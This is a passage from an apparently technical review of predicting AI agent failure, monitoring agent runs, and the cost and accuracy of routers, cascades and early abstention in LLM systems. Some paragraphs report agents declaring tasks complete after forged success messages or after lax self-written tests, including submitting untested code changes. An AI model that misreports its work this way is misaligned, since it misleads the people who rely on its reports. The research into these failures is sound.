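For the same four models, confidence after a run was a much better guide to success when failures were easy to see. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, its AUROCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. In AppWorld, where agents carry out errands across simulated apps, they ranged from 0.58 to 0.83. A failed AppWorld run often shows no errors, because each app can report success even if the agent has chosen the wrong date.

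Past results can reveal some of these hidden failures. Zhang and colleagues looked up 50 similar tasks on which the model had reported similar confidence, and calculated its success rate on them. They also showed the model this record and let it revise its confidence. Averaging the success rate and the revised confidence raised the mean AUROC on AppWorld from 0.72 to 0.86. The method needs outcomes from an independent source. When the researchers replaced the real outcomes with the model's own judgements, the method did worse than with no outcomes at all.

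Agents also accept misleading signs of success from their surroundings. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests in which researchers changed how websites behaved to make tasks harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return a purchase, received a forged success message and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in about 65% of the altered runs. Of the runs they declared complete, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 58% of Sonnet 4.6's had failed.

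Tests that an agent writes for itself can be just as misleading. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed programs for engineering simulations. In one, GPT-5.6 Luna had to calculate how a solid object moves under load. Its test allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a program that predicted no movement would have passed. Luna's actual program passed this test but failed all six of the benchmark's checks. In 15 other cases, the agent changed its code after testing and submitted it without testing again.

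### Hard task or bad attempt?

An early warning may mean only that the task is hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A monitor that scored each run only by its task's success rate would have an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task, because every attempt at the same task would get the same score.

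Real monitors show a similar pattern. In a set of about 80,000 coding runs, a monitor that read the first five turns had an AUROC of 0.69 across all runs but only 0.54 when comparing attempts at the same task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) tested recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5. A score based only on how often other models had failed each task reached an AUROC of 0.92, while monitors that read the first 20 steps reached about 0.62. Adding a monitor's score to predictions based on the task's difficulty and the model's general ability did not measurably improve them.

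In Kaddour and colleagues' comparison, each model attempted each task once, so an assessor could do well by recognising hard tasks, without using the patch. The advance assessor had only the task and the code. A reviewer that also had the patch could rank the same runs worse if a plausible patch distracted it, even though the patch would help a better judge.

Advance checks also seem to have considerable room to improve. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 coding runs across four combinations of model and agent software. Differences between tasks, rather than between attempts at the same task, accounted for 71% to 82% of the variation in outcomes. An advance check based on each task's true success rate could therefore account for most of that variation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a trained predictor by Ge and colleagues that reached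 an AUROC of 0.79 on SWE-bench Verified from the problem statement alone, and 0.84 with other information about the task. Both figures are well above those for the advance estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' test, although that test used harder tasks.

Only a check on the finished work can distinguish a model's successful attempts at a task from its failed attempts at the same task. Suvarna and colleagues gave models 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each command-line task and asked them to pick the one most likely to have succeeded. On the easier of two benchmarks, picking at random would have found a successful attempt 42.0% of the time, and a perfect judge would have found one 85.0% of the time. GLM-5.2 found one 64.6% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B, judging its own work, did so 54.2% of the time. On one task where only one of the 32 attempts succeeded, Qwen rated 31 as successes, while GLM-5.2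 picked the one that worked.

More capable agents may be harder to monitor. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the stronger the model, the harder it was to tell its successful attempts from its failed attempts at the same task. The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differed in other ways too, so greater ability may not be the cause. But a monitor tested on a weak agent may not work on a stronger one.

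### Whether to stop part way

A midway check helps only if it leads to a better action than letting the agent continue. Shi and Assunção distinguish three reasons for failure. If the task is too hard for most models, the system should stop or ask a person. If the model is weak, the system should switch to a stronger one. If a capable model has gone wrong on this attempt, it should try again. A monitor that mainly detects hard tasks will recommend retries where they are least likely to work.

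Srinivasan and colleagues examined the decision to restart after 20,000 tokens. By then, 88% of the active runs in their largest collection had already run a test, and 33% had edited code. Even so, the monitors' predictions of which attempts at the same task would succeed were close to chance, with AUROCs near 0.50 in all four settings. Training a small language model on pairs of successful and failed attempts did not help. At 60,000 tokens, the AUROC in the largest collection was only 0.56, and 77% of the runs had already ended.

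If the system abandons a task because of such a monitor, it has in effect used 20,000 tokens on an advance check. It could have made the same judgement about the task before starting, using almost no tokens.

Restarting did not work well either. The researchers replayed recorded runs with a combined limit of 75,000 tokens for both attempts, and restarted the half with the lowest scores. This cut the share of tasks solved from 46.2% to 41.5% in the largest collection, and from 28.7% to 20.7% in the worst case. The agent had only 55,000 tokens left for the new attempt and lost everything it had learned about the code in the first. Letting the agent continue solved more tasks at lower cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of settings, token limits and thresholds.

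A restart can work better if it keeps the useful part of the first attempt. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a result from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) in which restarting from scratch raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B only from 66.6% to 66.8%, but carrying over the code edits raised it to 71.8%.

Better monitors might justify stopping some runs. In a replay of 250 tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated that a monitor would need an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task before stopping early solved more tasks within the budget. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) raised early failure prediction from near chance to a useful level by training a small monitor on past outcomes. But training may mainly teach a model to recognise hard tasks. This happened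 in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, where training improved early forecasts across tasks, but they stayed at chance when comparing attempts at the same task.

*Last Step Matters* found that, on research tasks, retrying when the final confidence was low gave better results than intervening during the run. The agent had to complete the whole first attempt, but the system then had a much more reliable reason to reject it.

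### What a larger test would need

Settling the question would require many more tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, a study would need roughly 500 to 900 tasks if the difference were as large as Claude's 0.09, and roughly 1,900 to 3,800 if it were GPT's 0.04. These estimates assume that Kaddour and colleagues' confidence intervals would narrow with the square root of the number of tasks. The lower figures also assume a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the early and late AUROCs, while the higher figures assume no correlation.

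The agent should also attempt each task several times, so that researchers can measure separately how well each estimate identifies hard tasks and how well it identifies bad attempts. They should include a simple predictor that sees only the task as a baseline, because a midway monitor that can't beat it is getting no useful information from the run.

A study should collect estimates from both the working agent and a separate assessor on the same tasks. Some assessors should see only the patch, some should see the full record of the run, and some should be able to run tests. This would show whether late estimates fail because a finished patch is reassuring or because the reviewer has too little evidence. An assessor who estimates before the attempt should have time to explore the code, so that a later estimate doesn't have an advantage merely because the later assessor has read it.

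Midway estimates should come after a fixed number of steps or tokens, because a run's total length isn't known until it ends. Choosing checkpoints by percentage can also reveal that length, which helps to predict the outcome. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt an existing monitor, its AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% mark but 0.57 at a fixed checkpoint after a similar number of turns. Predicting from the run's final length alone gave 0.61. Kaddour and colleagues and *Last Step Matters* both used percentages, so their midway results may be somewhat better than a working system could achieve.

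## How much computation does an early decision save?

An early decision saves the computation the system would otherwise have used before deferring. If that is a single answer from a small model, the saving is usually a small part of the total. The saving is much larger if the later check needs several answers, or if deciding early avoids a call to a large model. An early decision that is less accurate than a later one can cancel any of these savings.

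### The cost of one skipped answer

Suppose a small model uses *c* units of computation per query, a large one uses *C*, and the system escalates a share *e* of its queries to the large model. A cascade runs the small model on every query, so it uses *c* + *eC* per query on average. An equally accurate router that escalates the same share runs the small model only on the queries it keeps, so it uses (1 − *e*)*c* + *eC* and saves *ec*. In the rule for attempting a task, *c* is the computation the attempt uses.

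If the system escalates 30% of queries (*e* = 0.3), and the large model uses *C* = 20 units of computation per query and the small model *c* = 1, the cascade uses an average of 7.0 units per query and the router 6.7, a saving of 4%. If the small model uses 5 units instead, the averages are 11.0 and 9.5, and the saving is 14%. However many queries the system escalates, the router can't save more than *c*/(*c* + *C*) of the cascade's computation, which is about 5% in the first case and 20% in the second.

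In May 2026, GPT-4o cost about 17 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini. Llama 3.3 70B cost about nine times as much as Llama 3.1 8B and about three times as much as Qwen2.5 7B. If both models in a pair write answers of equal length and the system escalates 30% of queries, the router saves about 5% with the GPT-4o pair, 8% with the two Llama models and 16% with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B.

A small loss of accuracy can outweigh savings of this size. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 40, as in the earlier worked example, the saving of 0.3 per query disappears once the router's accuracy is 0.75 percentage points below the cascade's. The saving of 1.5 would offset a drop of 3.75 points.

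Routing also takes some computation, but it can take very little. The router in *LLM Router* (2026) bases its choice on the activations a model computes while reading the query, and it added about half a second to responses that took 64 seconds on average. A simpler router, which used a numerical summary of the text, was a third of a second faster, but its choices were worse. Its accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 76.0%, and its total cost per query was $0.0303, compared with $0.0273, even though the researchers counted the simpler router's computation as free.

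### A router and a cascade on five benchmarks

In the first version of his paper, from May 2026, Bouchard compared the two designs using eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. The cascades used two models and escalated to the second when the first one's token probabilities suggested low confidence. The router used only the question. For each model, a simple classifier used a numerical summary of the question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The router picked the model with the highest predicted chance of success after subtracting a penalty for cost.

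The table shows each signal's average AUROC for predicting whether a model's answer is correct, the router's median accuracy lead over the best cascade, and each design's cost reduction at 90% of the top accuracy.

| Benchmark | Cascade AUROC | Router AUROC | Router's lead (points) | Cost cut, cascade | Cost cut, router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.71 | 0.66 | +0.3 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
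| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.75 | 0.49 | −3.2 | 74.5% | 59.9% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.65 | 0.72 | +0.2 | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.70 | 0.61 | +1.4 | 15.1% | 26.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.77 | 0.73 | +1.8 | 56.1% | 64.9% |

The router beat the cascade on four benchmarks, although its signal was weaker on three of them. To find out why, Bouchard ran a cascade that used the router's own predictions as its signal but always ran the cheap model first. The router beat this cascade on the same four benchmarks, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. He concluded that the router's advantage came from not having to run the cheap model first.

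That is probably not the whole explanation, because the router could choose among several models while each cascade used only two. On LiveCodeBench, the router cut the cost to 35.1% of the original and the cascade cut it to 43.9%, so the router cost a fifth less than the cascade. Skipping the cheap model's answer could save that much only if the expensive model cost at most four times as much as the cheap one. Some of the saving may therefore have come from sending queries to mid-priced models.

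On TriviaQA, the router cost 57% more than the cascade at the same accuracy. Its summary of the question contained almost no information about which answers would be right (AUROC 0.49), so it could not send the difficult questions to better models. Cencerrado and colleagues showed with their probes that trivia isn't always so unpredictable. Bouchard intended his router as a diagnostic tool rather than a competitive design, and a better one might have done well on TriviaQA too.

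The later version of the paper omits this comparison and studies how many models a cascade should contain. Two-model cascades raised accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 points over the best single model for the same budget. In 118 of 135 comparisons, allowing three, four or five models did not improve on two, and it never added more than 0.43 points. Each extra stage gives the system another chance to stop early, but if it doesn't stop, it has to generate another answer.

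### When the later check needs several answers

Some of the better checks after an attempt compare several answers to the same question. If the smaller model answers *k* times, the cascade uses *kc* + *eC* units of compute, and an equally accurate router saves (*k* − 1 + *e*)*c*. With *c* = 1, *C* = 20 and *e* = 0.3, going from one sample to ten raises the cascade's compute from 7 to 16, while the router still uses 6.7, so the saving rises from 4% to 58%.

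Sampling can even cost more than sending every query to the expensive model. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, derive the break-even point. Measured in answers from the small model, a cascade costs *k* + *eγ*, where *γ* is the cost of one answer from the large model. Using the large model for everything costs *γ*. The cascade is therefore cheaper only if

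*γ* > *k*/(1 − *e*).

Suppose a system draws ten samples from the small model for every query, then escalates 30% of queries to the large model. This uses less computation than sending every query to the large model only if a large-model call takes more than 14.3 times as much computation as a small-model sample. If the system escalates only 10% of queries, the ratio must still exceed 11.1.

The researchers tested this on 250 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using the 1-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. They sent the large model the problems on which ten answers from the small model disagreed most, as measured by semantic entropy. The small model alone was right 37.2% of the time and the large one 48.4%. Sending 56% of the problems to the large model raised accuracy to 52.8%, because the small model kept some problems that only it could solve. But this used 16.7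 units of computation per problem, compared with 12 for using the large model every time.

Five samples were enough to make the method worthwhile. They predicted the small model's errors as well as ten did (AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.86), while three were noticeably worse (0.79). The system combined semantic entropy with token probabilities and escalated 40% of problems to the large model. It reached 50.8% accuracy, slightly higher than always using the large model, and used 9.8 units of computation, 18% less.

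The extra samples also improve the answer, because the system gives the most common answer among them. The small model's accuracy rose from 31.2% with three samples to 39.2% with ten. A router that gets a single answer for each query it keeps would avoid the extra computation but lose this gain in accuracy.

These costs are rough, since the researchers assumed that a model with 12 times as many parameters costs 12 times as much to run. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026), which combines a router with a cascade, instead measures costs on the hardware that serves the models, because costs depend on the hardware and how busy it is. Cost estimates can also leave out the check itself. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points to a reported saving of up to 60% that does not appear to account for the cost of the model that chose among the sampled answers.

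Pishehvar and colleagues also tried an advance check that needed no samples and instead looked up how both models had done on similar past questions. At an escalation rate of 56%, they put its use at 6.8 units per problem, or about 7.2 after adding the small model's answers to the problems it keeps. It predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with 0.87 for the samples. Building the collection of past questions also took 3,300 units. By their figures, the savings over always using the large model would offset this after about 635 queries.

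The price ratio between the models therefore affects whether it is cheaper to defer before or after an attempt. In *SATER*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this with small models that they had trained to answer briefly and to refuse questions the models would probably get wrong. The system can treat a refusal as an advance check and escalate immediately. It can also run a cascade that draws ten responses, some of which may be refusals, and escalates if too few agree.

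If all answers are the same length, ten samples from the cheap model cost 73% as much as one answer from the expensive model at a price ratio of 13.75, but only 10% as much at a ratio of 100. Deciding in advance was therefore better value at low ratios. The cascade with refusals overtook the advance checks at a ratio of 25. A cascade whose model had learned to be brief but not to refuse matched a standard trained router only at a ratio of 50, and overtook it at 100.

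Refusals helped the cascade because they are very short. The table gives the average number of tokens the small model wrote before the system switched to the large one, which measures the extra wait.

| Small model | Original cascade | Trained to be brief | Trained to refuse as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 304 | 111 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 422 | 270 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 466 | 284 | 5 |

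Shen and colleagues report that their method cut computation by more than half at comparable performance, and the cascade's delay by more than 80%. Part of the saving comes from shorter answers rather than earlier decisions.

They also found that cascades worked better on mathematics and that advance checks worked better on factual questions, whereas Bouchard found that a cascade worked better on the factual questions in TriviaQA. Their cascade relied on agreement between samples, which can be high when a model has learned something false. Their advance check was the model's own trained refusal. Bouchard's cascade used token probabilities, and his advance check failed to identify which trivia questions were hard. The quality of each signal seems to matter more than whether the questions are factual.

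### When is a call to the larger model useful?

An early decision can also waste computation by calling the large model when it would not help. Pishehvar and colleagues distinguish three things that a signal for escalation might predict:

1. The small model is wrong and the large model is right, so escalating corrects the answer.
2. The small model is wrong, whether or not the large model would do better.
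3. The large model is right, whether or not the small model is too.

Only the first means that escalating improves the answer. The accuracies they report for GSM8K imply the following breakdown.

| Small model | Large model | Share of problems | Effect of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 28.4% | Extra cost only |
| Wrong | Right | 20.0% | Corrects the answer |
| Right | Wrong | 8.8% | Spoils the answer |
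| Wrong | Wrong | 42.8% | Extra cost only |

A perfect detector of the small model's errors would send 62.8% of these problems to the large model. If it flagged only the errors that the large model can fix, it would send 20% and reach the same accuracy, 57.2%.

Disagreement between the small model's samples detected its errors better (AUROC of 0.87) than it detected the errors worth escalating (0.73). This is unsurprising, because disagreement within one model gives no direct evidence about whether another model would also find the problem hard. It also weakly predicted the large model's failures (0.64), since some problems are hard for both models.

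The later version of Bouchard's paper includes a formula for how much this overlap costs. Let *π*₁ and *π*₂ be the two models' accuracies, and let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the AUROCs of the small model's confidence for predicting whether each of them is right. Averaged over all escalation rates, the gain in accuracy compared with escalating at random is

*π*₁(1 − *π*₁)(*A*₁ − ½) − *π*₂(1 − *π*₂)(*A*₂ − ½).

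With the GSM8K figures, the first term is 8.7 percentage points and the second is 3.5, which leaves a gain of 5.2 points. This is close to the average gain that Pishehvar and colleagues measured at different escalation rates. If the small model's confidence had been unrelated to the large model's success, the gain would have been 8.7 points.

Bouchard tested the same effect with simulated confidence scores. All of them predicted the first model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.9, but some reflected only that model's errors and others mostly reflected difficulty shared by all the models. On MMLU, the gain over random escalation was 4.5 points with the first kind and 1.4 with the second. On SimpleQA, the first kind gained 3.2 points over random escalation and the second lost 1.8.

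If a signal only measures how difficult a question is, a much simpler calculation may work as well. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore compare each signal with a simple estimate of difficulty. On invented arithmetic problems, ten samples from the small model predicted its errors with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations gave 0.84 and 0.83. A few lines of code could have computed this product before any model ran, so the samples did not add enough to justify the extra computation.

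The result on GSM8K was the opposite. The researchers measured difficulty by the number of calculations in the official solution, which a real system would not have. This measure had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.87 for the samples, so the samples contained information about the small model's answers that the length of the solution did not.

Escalation is often most useful for questions of medium difficulty, because both models solve the easy ones and neither solves the hardest. Ranking questions by difficulty alone would escalate the hardest first, even though neither model can solve them. The researchers therefore also score each question by how often escalation helped on others of similar difficulty. They recommend comparing a signal with whichever of the two difficulty measures does better.

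They also recommend counting the questions that the small model gets right and the large one gets wrong before spending anything on a signal. Choosing between the two models can't raise accuracy above the large model's by more than these questions' share of the total. That share was 8.8 points on GSM8K but only 2.1 on the invented arithmetic. When it is small, selective escalation can still save money, but a developer shouldn't expect it to improve accuracy.

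### Declining before the larger model runs

A cascade can save more computation if its first model can abstain for the whole system. Suppose the first model uses *c* = 1 unit of computation per answer and the second uses *C* = 20. Skipping the first model's answer on 30% of queries saves 0.3 units per query on average. The system would need to abstain before running the second model on only 1.5% of queries to save the same amount.

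In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) give the small model two confidence thresholds. The system releases the small model's answer if its confidence is above the higher threshold, passes the question to a large model if it is between the two, and abstains if it is below the lower one. This decision comes after the small model's attempt but before the large model's. It relies on the same questions being hard for both models, so that the small model's low confidence can predict that the large model would abstain too.

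In their example, the large model would abstain on 30% of queries. The small model identifies a fifth of these, and four out of five of its early abstentions are correct. It therefore abstains on 7.5% of all queries, 6% correctly and 1.5% unnecessarily. If each early abstention saves 90% of a query's computation, total computation falls by 6.75%, and the overall abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%.

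The researchers then tested 16 pairs of models on six benchmarks, including medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and news summaries (XSum). They compared the results with those of cascades in which only the second model could abstain. "Overall loss" combines errors, computing costs and abstentions, averaged over users who weigh them differently.

| Benchmark | Cost | Error rate | Abstention rate | Overall loss |
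|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −4.1% | −6.8% | +3.7 points | −1.2% |
| MedMCQA | −11.1% | −1.6% | +2.2 points | −1.9% |
| MMLU | −15.2% | −3.2% | +3.0 points | −3.2% |
| TriviaQA | −7.5% | −1.4% | +2.0 points | +2.0% |
| TruthfulQA | −19.7% | −2.4% | +2.5 points | −1.7% |
| XSum | −20.3% | −14.6% | +11.0 points | −7.3% |
| Average | −13.0% | −5.0% | +4.1 points | −2.2% |

The overall improvement is much smaller than the 13% reduction in cost because the system answers fewer questions. The average error rate fell from 13.7% to 13.0%. If these rates are shares of all queries, as in the paper's definition of loss, then for every 100 queries the system made 0.7 fewer errors but abstained 4.1 more times, so it gave about 3.4 fewer correct answers. On TriviaQA, the added abstentions outweighed the savings.

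Zellinger and colleagues found that early abstention mainly benefits users who care about cost and don't mind some unanswered questions. The gains were often larger when the second model was very expensive. For Llama models with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, early abstention cut costs by 21% but raised the abstention rate by 11 percentage points.

### Stopping during the reasoning

A system with only one model can save computation by stopping a chain of reasoning that won't reach an answer. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with mathematics problems that lack a fact needed to solve them. Across four problem sets, 12 reasoning models abstained unprompted on only 0.5% to 9% of these problems on average.

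The models often wrote that something was missing. The researchers compiled 102 phrases that signal this kind of doubt, such as "impossible to determine", and counted them every 250 tokens. One rule divides the count by the number of tokens so far and stops the model if the result exceeds a limit. They set this limit at a level that about 95% of a set of answerable problems never reached. The other rule stops the model if the phrases appear significantly faster than they normally do on answerable problems.

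The two rules stopped the models on 47% to 75% of the unanswerable problems, depending on the problem set, and saved 38% to 70% of the tokens the models would have used on them. They also stopped the models on 0.8% to 5.5% of the answerable problems. Simply limiting the length of the reasoning was less reliable. It stopped the models on 21% of the answerable problems in one set, where the solutions were longer than those used to choose the limit.

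The total saving depends on what share of the questions a system receives are unanswerable. On the MMLU mathematics problems, the first rule stopped 75% of the unanswerable problems and saved 70% of the tokens on them. It also mistakenly stopped 2.6% of the answerable problems. If 10 of every 100 questions are unanswerable and all 100 take similar amounts of reasoning, the tokens saved on the unanswerable ones are about 7% of the total, and the rule makes 7.5 correct stops and about 2 mistaken ones. If only one in 100 is unanswerable, that saving falls to 0.7%, and the rule makes more than three mistaken stops for each correct one.

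Checking at fixed intervals also limits how much computation the rules can save on short problems. The rules did worst on the set with the shortest solutions, where many models finished before the first check at 250 tokens. More frequent checks could stop some of these attempts early, but there would be less reasoning left to skip.

In principle, a system could notice that a question lacks a necessary fact before it starts working. But when the researchers told the models to answer only if they were confident, the models abstained on no more than about 12% of the unanswerable problems in any set. The models seem to have needed some reasoning to find the gap, which may be why stopping midway worked better here than in the coding runs of Srinivasan and colleagues. Every attempt at a problem with a missing fact is worth stopping, but many of the coding tasks were solvable, so a monitor had to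 pick out the bad attempts.

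## Can the two checks be combined?

A system can use both checks, and it does best if it uses its first estimate again in the second decision. In the 1,000-task example, the later check passes 90% of right results and 30% of wrong ones. On easy tasks, 81% of attempts give a right result that passes and 3% give a wrong one that passes, so a passing result is wrong 3.6% of the time (0.03/0.84). On hard tasks, the shares are 18% and 24%, so a passing result is wrong 57% of the time (0.24/0.42). A system that has discarded its first estimate has only the overall error rate for passing results, 9.5%, so it releases passing results from both easy and hard tasks.

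### Keeping the early estimate

Bayes' rule can combine the two checks. Before the attempt, the odds of success are 9 to 1 on an easy task and 1 to 4 on a hard one. Passing the check after the attempt multiplies the odds by 3, because right results pass three times as often as wrong ones. The odds of being right become 27 to 1 (96%) for the easy task and 3 to 4 (43%) for the hard one. The threshold for releasing a finished result is 75%, so the system should release the easy task's result and defer on the hard task.

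In this example, most of the benefit of the early estimate comes from using it after the attempt. If the system attempts every task and then defers all the hard ones, the total cost falls from 7,320 to 6,240. Deferring the hard tasks before trying them saves another 400, the cost of 200 attempts.

The calculation assumes that the check works equally well on easy and hard tasks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-4o as judges of solutions to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. The judges accepted right answers less often on harder problems, while their rate of catching wrong answers showed no clear trend. If the check in the example passed only 60% of right results on hard tasks, a pass would double the odds that a result is right instead of tripling them, raising the chance to 33%. The system should therefore also give a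 pass less weight when the early estimate suggests that the task is hard.

Some systems decide whether to defer after attempting a task, without making a separate estimate beforehand. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes AutoMix, in which a model checks its own answer and a router decides whether to escalate based only on the model's confidence from that check.

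A later check that reads both the question and the answer may already capture much of the information in the early estimate. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) compared early and late estimates from the same method on the same responses by Qwen3-8B. The AUROC rose from 0.785 before the response to 0.884 after it in one domain, and from 0.650 to 0.725 in the other. The early estimate took 25 to 44 milliseconds, while the later one took tens to hundreds of seconds because the model had to write the response first.

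Saving the early signals matters more if something changes between the two checks. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) describes a system that first answers from memory, then uses the model's internal signals to decide whether to look for supporting text. If it does, the model answers again with that text, and a detector assesses the second answer. The detector can also use signals saved from the first answer, which show how the model handled the question before it had the text. Saving them adds almost no overhead. On unfamiliar question sets, combining several kinds of signal raised the AUROC by about 0.02 over the best single kind, but this result doesn't show how much the saved signals contributed.

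### How cascade routing works

A router can't change its choice after seeing an answer, and an ordinary cascade has to try its models in a fixed order. *Cascade routing*, which Dekoninck and colleagues introduced, removes both restrictions. For each query, the system repeats these steps:

1. It estimates the quality of each model's answer and the cost of getting it.
2. It scores each possible set of models by the expected quality of the best answer in the set, minus λ times the set's total cost.
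3. It picks the set with the highest score and runs the cheapest model in it that has not run yet.
4. It uses the output to update its estimates for all the models.
5. It scores the sets again, considering only those that include the models it has already run. If adding another model would not raise the score, it stops.

The number λ is the amount of quality the system will give up to save one unit of cost. The developer tunes it on past queries so that the average cost stays within a budget.

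In the paper's example, the first model costs 0.5 and has an estimated quality of 0.5, while the second costs 1 and has an estimated quality of 0.8. If λ is 0.1, the first model scores 0.45, the second scores 0.70 and running both scores 0.65, ignoring uncertainty in the estimates. The system therefore skips the first model and runs the second. If the output is so poor that the second model's estimated quality drops to 0.1, stopping scores 0 and running the first model as well scores 0.35, so the system runs it. If λ is 1, cost matters more, so the system starts with the first model.

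Uncertainty can make a second model worth running even if its estimated quality is no higher than the first's. If two models each have a 50% chance of being right and their errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one is right, although the system still needs a way to recognise the right answer.

An ordinary cascade runs the next model if the latest answer's estimated quality is below a threshold. Dekoninck and colleagues show that this rule matches their improved cascade only under restrictive conditions, one of which is that the quality estimates for models that have not run yet are the same for every query. The threshold rule therefore takes no account of early evidence that the next model will also fail.

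The researchers' proof that cascade routing is optimal holds only when its current estimates are treated as fixed. The method doesn't account for how the next output might change those estimates, so it can undervalue an attempt that takes little compute and is useful mainly for the information it provides. That same benefit lowered the threshold for attempting a task when the system could defer later.

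### How estimate quality affects the gains

Cascade routing can benefit from estimates made both before and after the system generates an answer. If the later estimate is hardly better than the early one, the system gains little by generating an answer first and should route the query directly. If the early estimate is poor but the later one is good, a cascade works better.

To test this, Dekoninck and colleagues used RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from 11 models. They took the true quality of each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and added random noise to simulate imperfect estimates. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.6 for estimates made before an answer and 0.3 for those made after it in the low-noise setting, and 2.4 and 1.2 in the high-noise setting. They also tested estimators built from observable features on other benchmarks. The table gives average quality, in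 percent, across budgets from the cheapest model's cost to the most expensive model's. "Mixing models" means choosing between models without looking at the query.

| Strategy | RouterBench, low noise | RouterBench, high noise | SWE-Bench, 10 models | Mathematics and code | Reasoning, Gemma models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing models | 70.5 | 70.5 | 40.5 | 45.2 | 54.1 |
| Routing | 83.3 | 72.7 | 40.5 | 58.2 | 58.4 |
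| Threshold cascade | 84.5 | 69.8 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 56.2 |
| Improved cascade | 84.5 | 70.3 | 53.2 | 52.6 | 56.2 |
| Cascade routing | 87.2 | 74.4 | 54.1 | 58.2 | 59.7 |

The researchers also varied the noise in the early and later estimates separately, using five models. Cascade routing beat routing by up to 12 points and cascading by up to 8. Routing was hurt most by noise in the early estimate, and cascading by noise in the later one.

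On SWE-Bench, cascade routing beat routing by 14 points, but the later check used the benchmark's own tests to decide whether each patch was right. A developer fixing a new bug wouldn't have those tests. The early estimates used only the length of the bug report and the project it came from, and routing with them was no better than mixing models. Cascade routing's lead over the improved cascade was within the margin of error, so most of the gain came from a better stopping rule rather than from choosing the order of the models.

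The threshold cascade did badly on SWE-Bench despite its perfect check. Because the check only passes or fails a patch, the cascade can either accept the first patch regardless of the result or keep calling models until one passes. The improved cascade also accounts for whether later models are likely to do better, so it can stop on a task that none of them is likely to solve.

On mathematics and code, the early estimate was strong because the models specialised in one subject or the other and the estimator knew which benchmark each question came from. The later check was weak, and cascade routing did no better than routing. For the Gemma models, whose estimators were weak, cascade routing gained 1.3 points over routing.

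### Routing groups of queries, then checking answers

*Cluster, Route, Escalate* uses a simpler combination that needs fewer estimates. The system groups past queries by text similarity and measures each model's error rate and cost on each group. It then assigns each group to the model that best balances error rate and cost within a budget, so hard groups go straight to a strong model. When a group is assigned to a cheaper model, a small classifier uses the question and answer to estimate the chance that the answer is right. The system escalates if that chance is below 50%.

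The researchers tested this on 201 telecommunications mathematics problems from TeleMath, with nine models to choose from. With a budget of 20 milliseconds per output token, routing alone got 58.9% of the problems right and took 17.3 milliseconds per token. Adding the later check raised accuracy to 64.2% and the time to 19.1 milliseconds. With a budget of 25 milliseconds, the check raised accuracy from 64.7% to 67.4% and the time from 20.4 to 21.5 milliseconds. The strong model alone scored 67.3% and took 29.0 milliseconds per token.

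The saving depends on which resource the developer measures. At the larger budget, the combined system took 194 seconds per request, because some of its models reasoned at length. Gemma4-26B without reasoning took 36 seconds and scored 66.3%. Setting the budget in seconds per request led to a different choice of models.

Early routing mainly saved time. With the later check in place, using the groups cut the time per token by 26% to 34%, while accuracy stayed similar.

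Some of the later check's benefit came simply from using the strong model more often. To measure how much, the researchers compared the check with escalating the same number of randomly chosen answers.

| Benchmark | No escalation | Random escalation | Escalation by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleMath | 58.9% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| TeleQnA (telecommunications knowledge) | 66.6% | 70.5% | 73.5% |
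| AIME (competition mathematics) | 74.0% | 77.0% | 83.1% |

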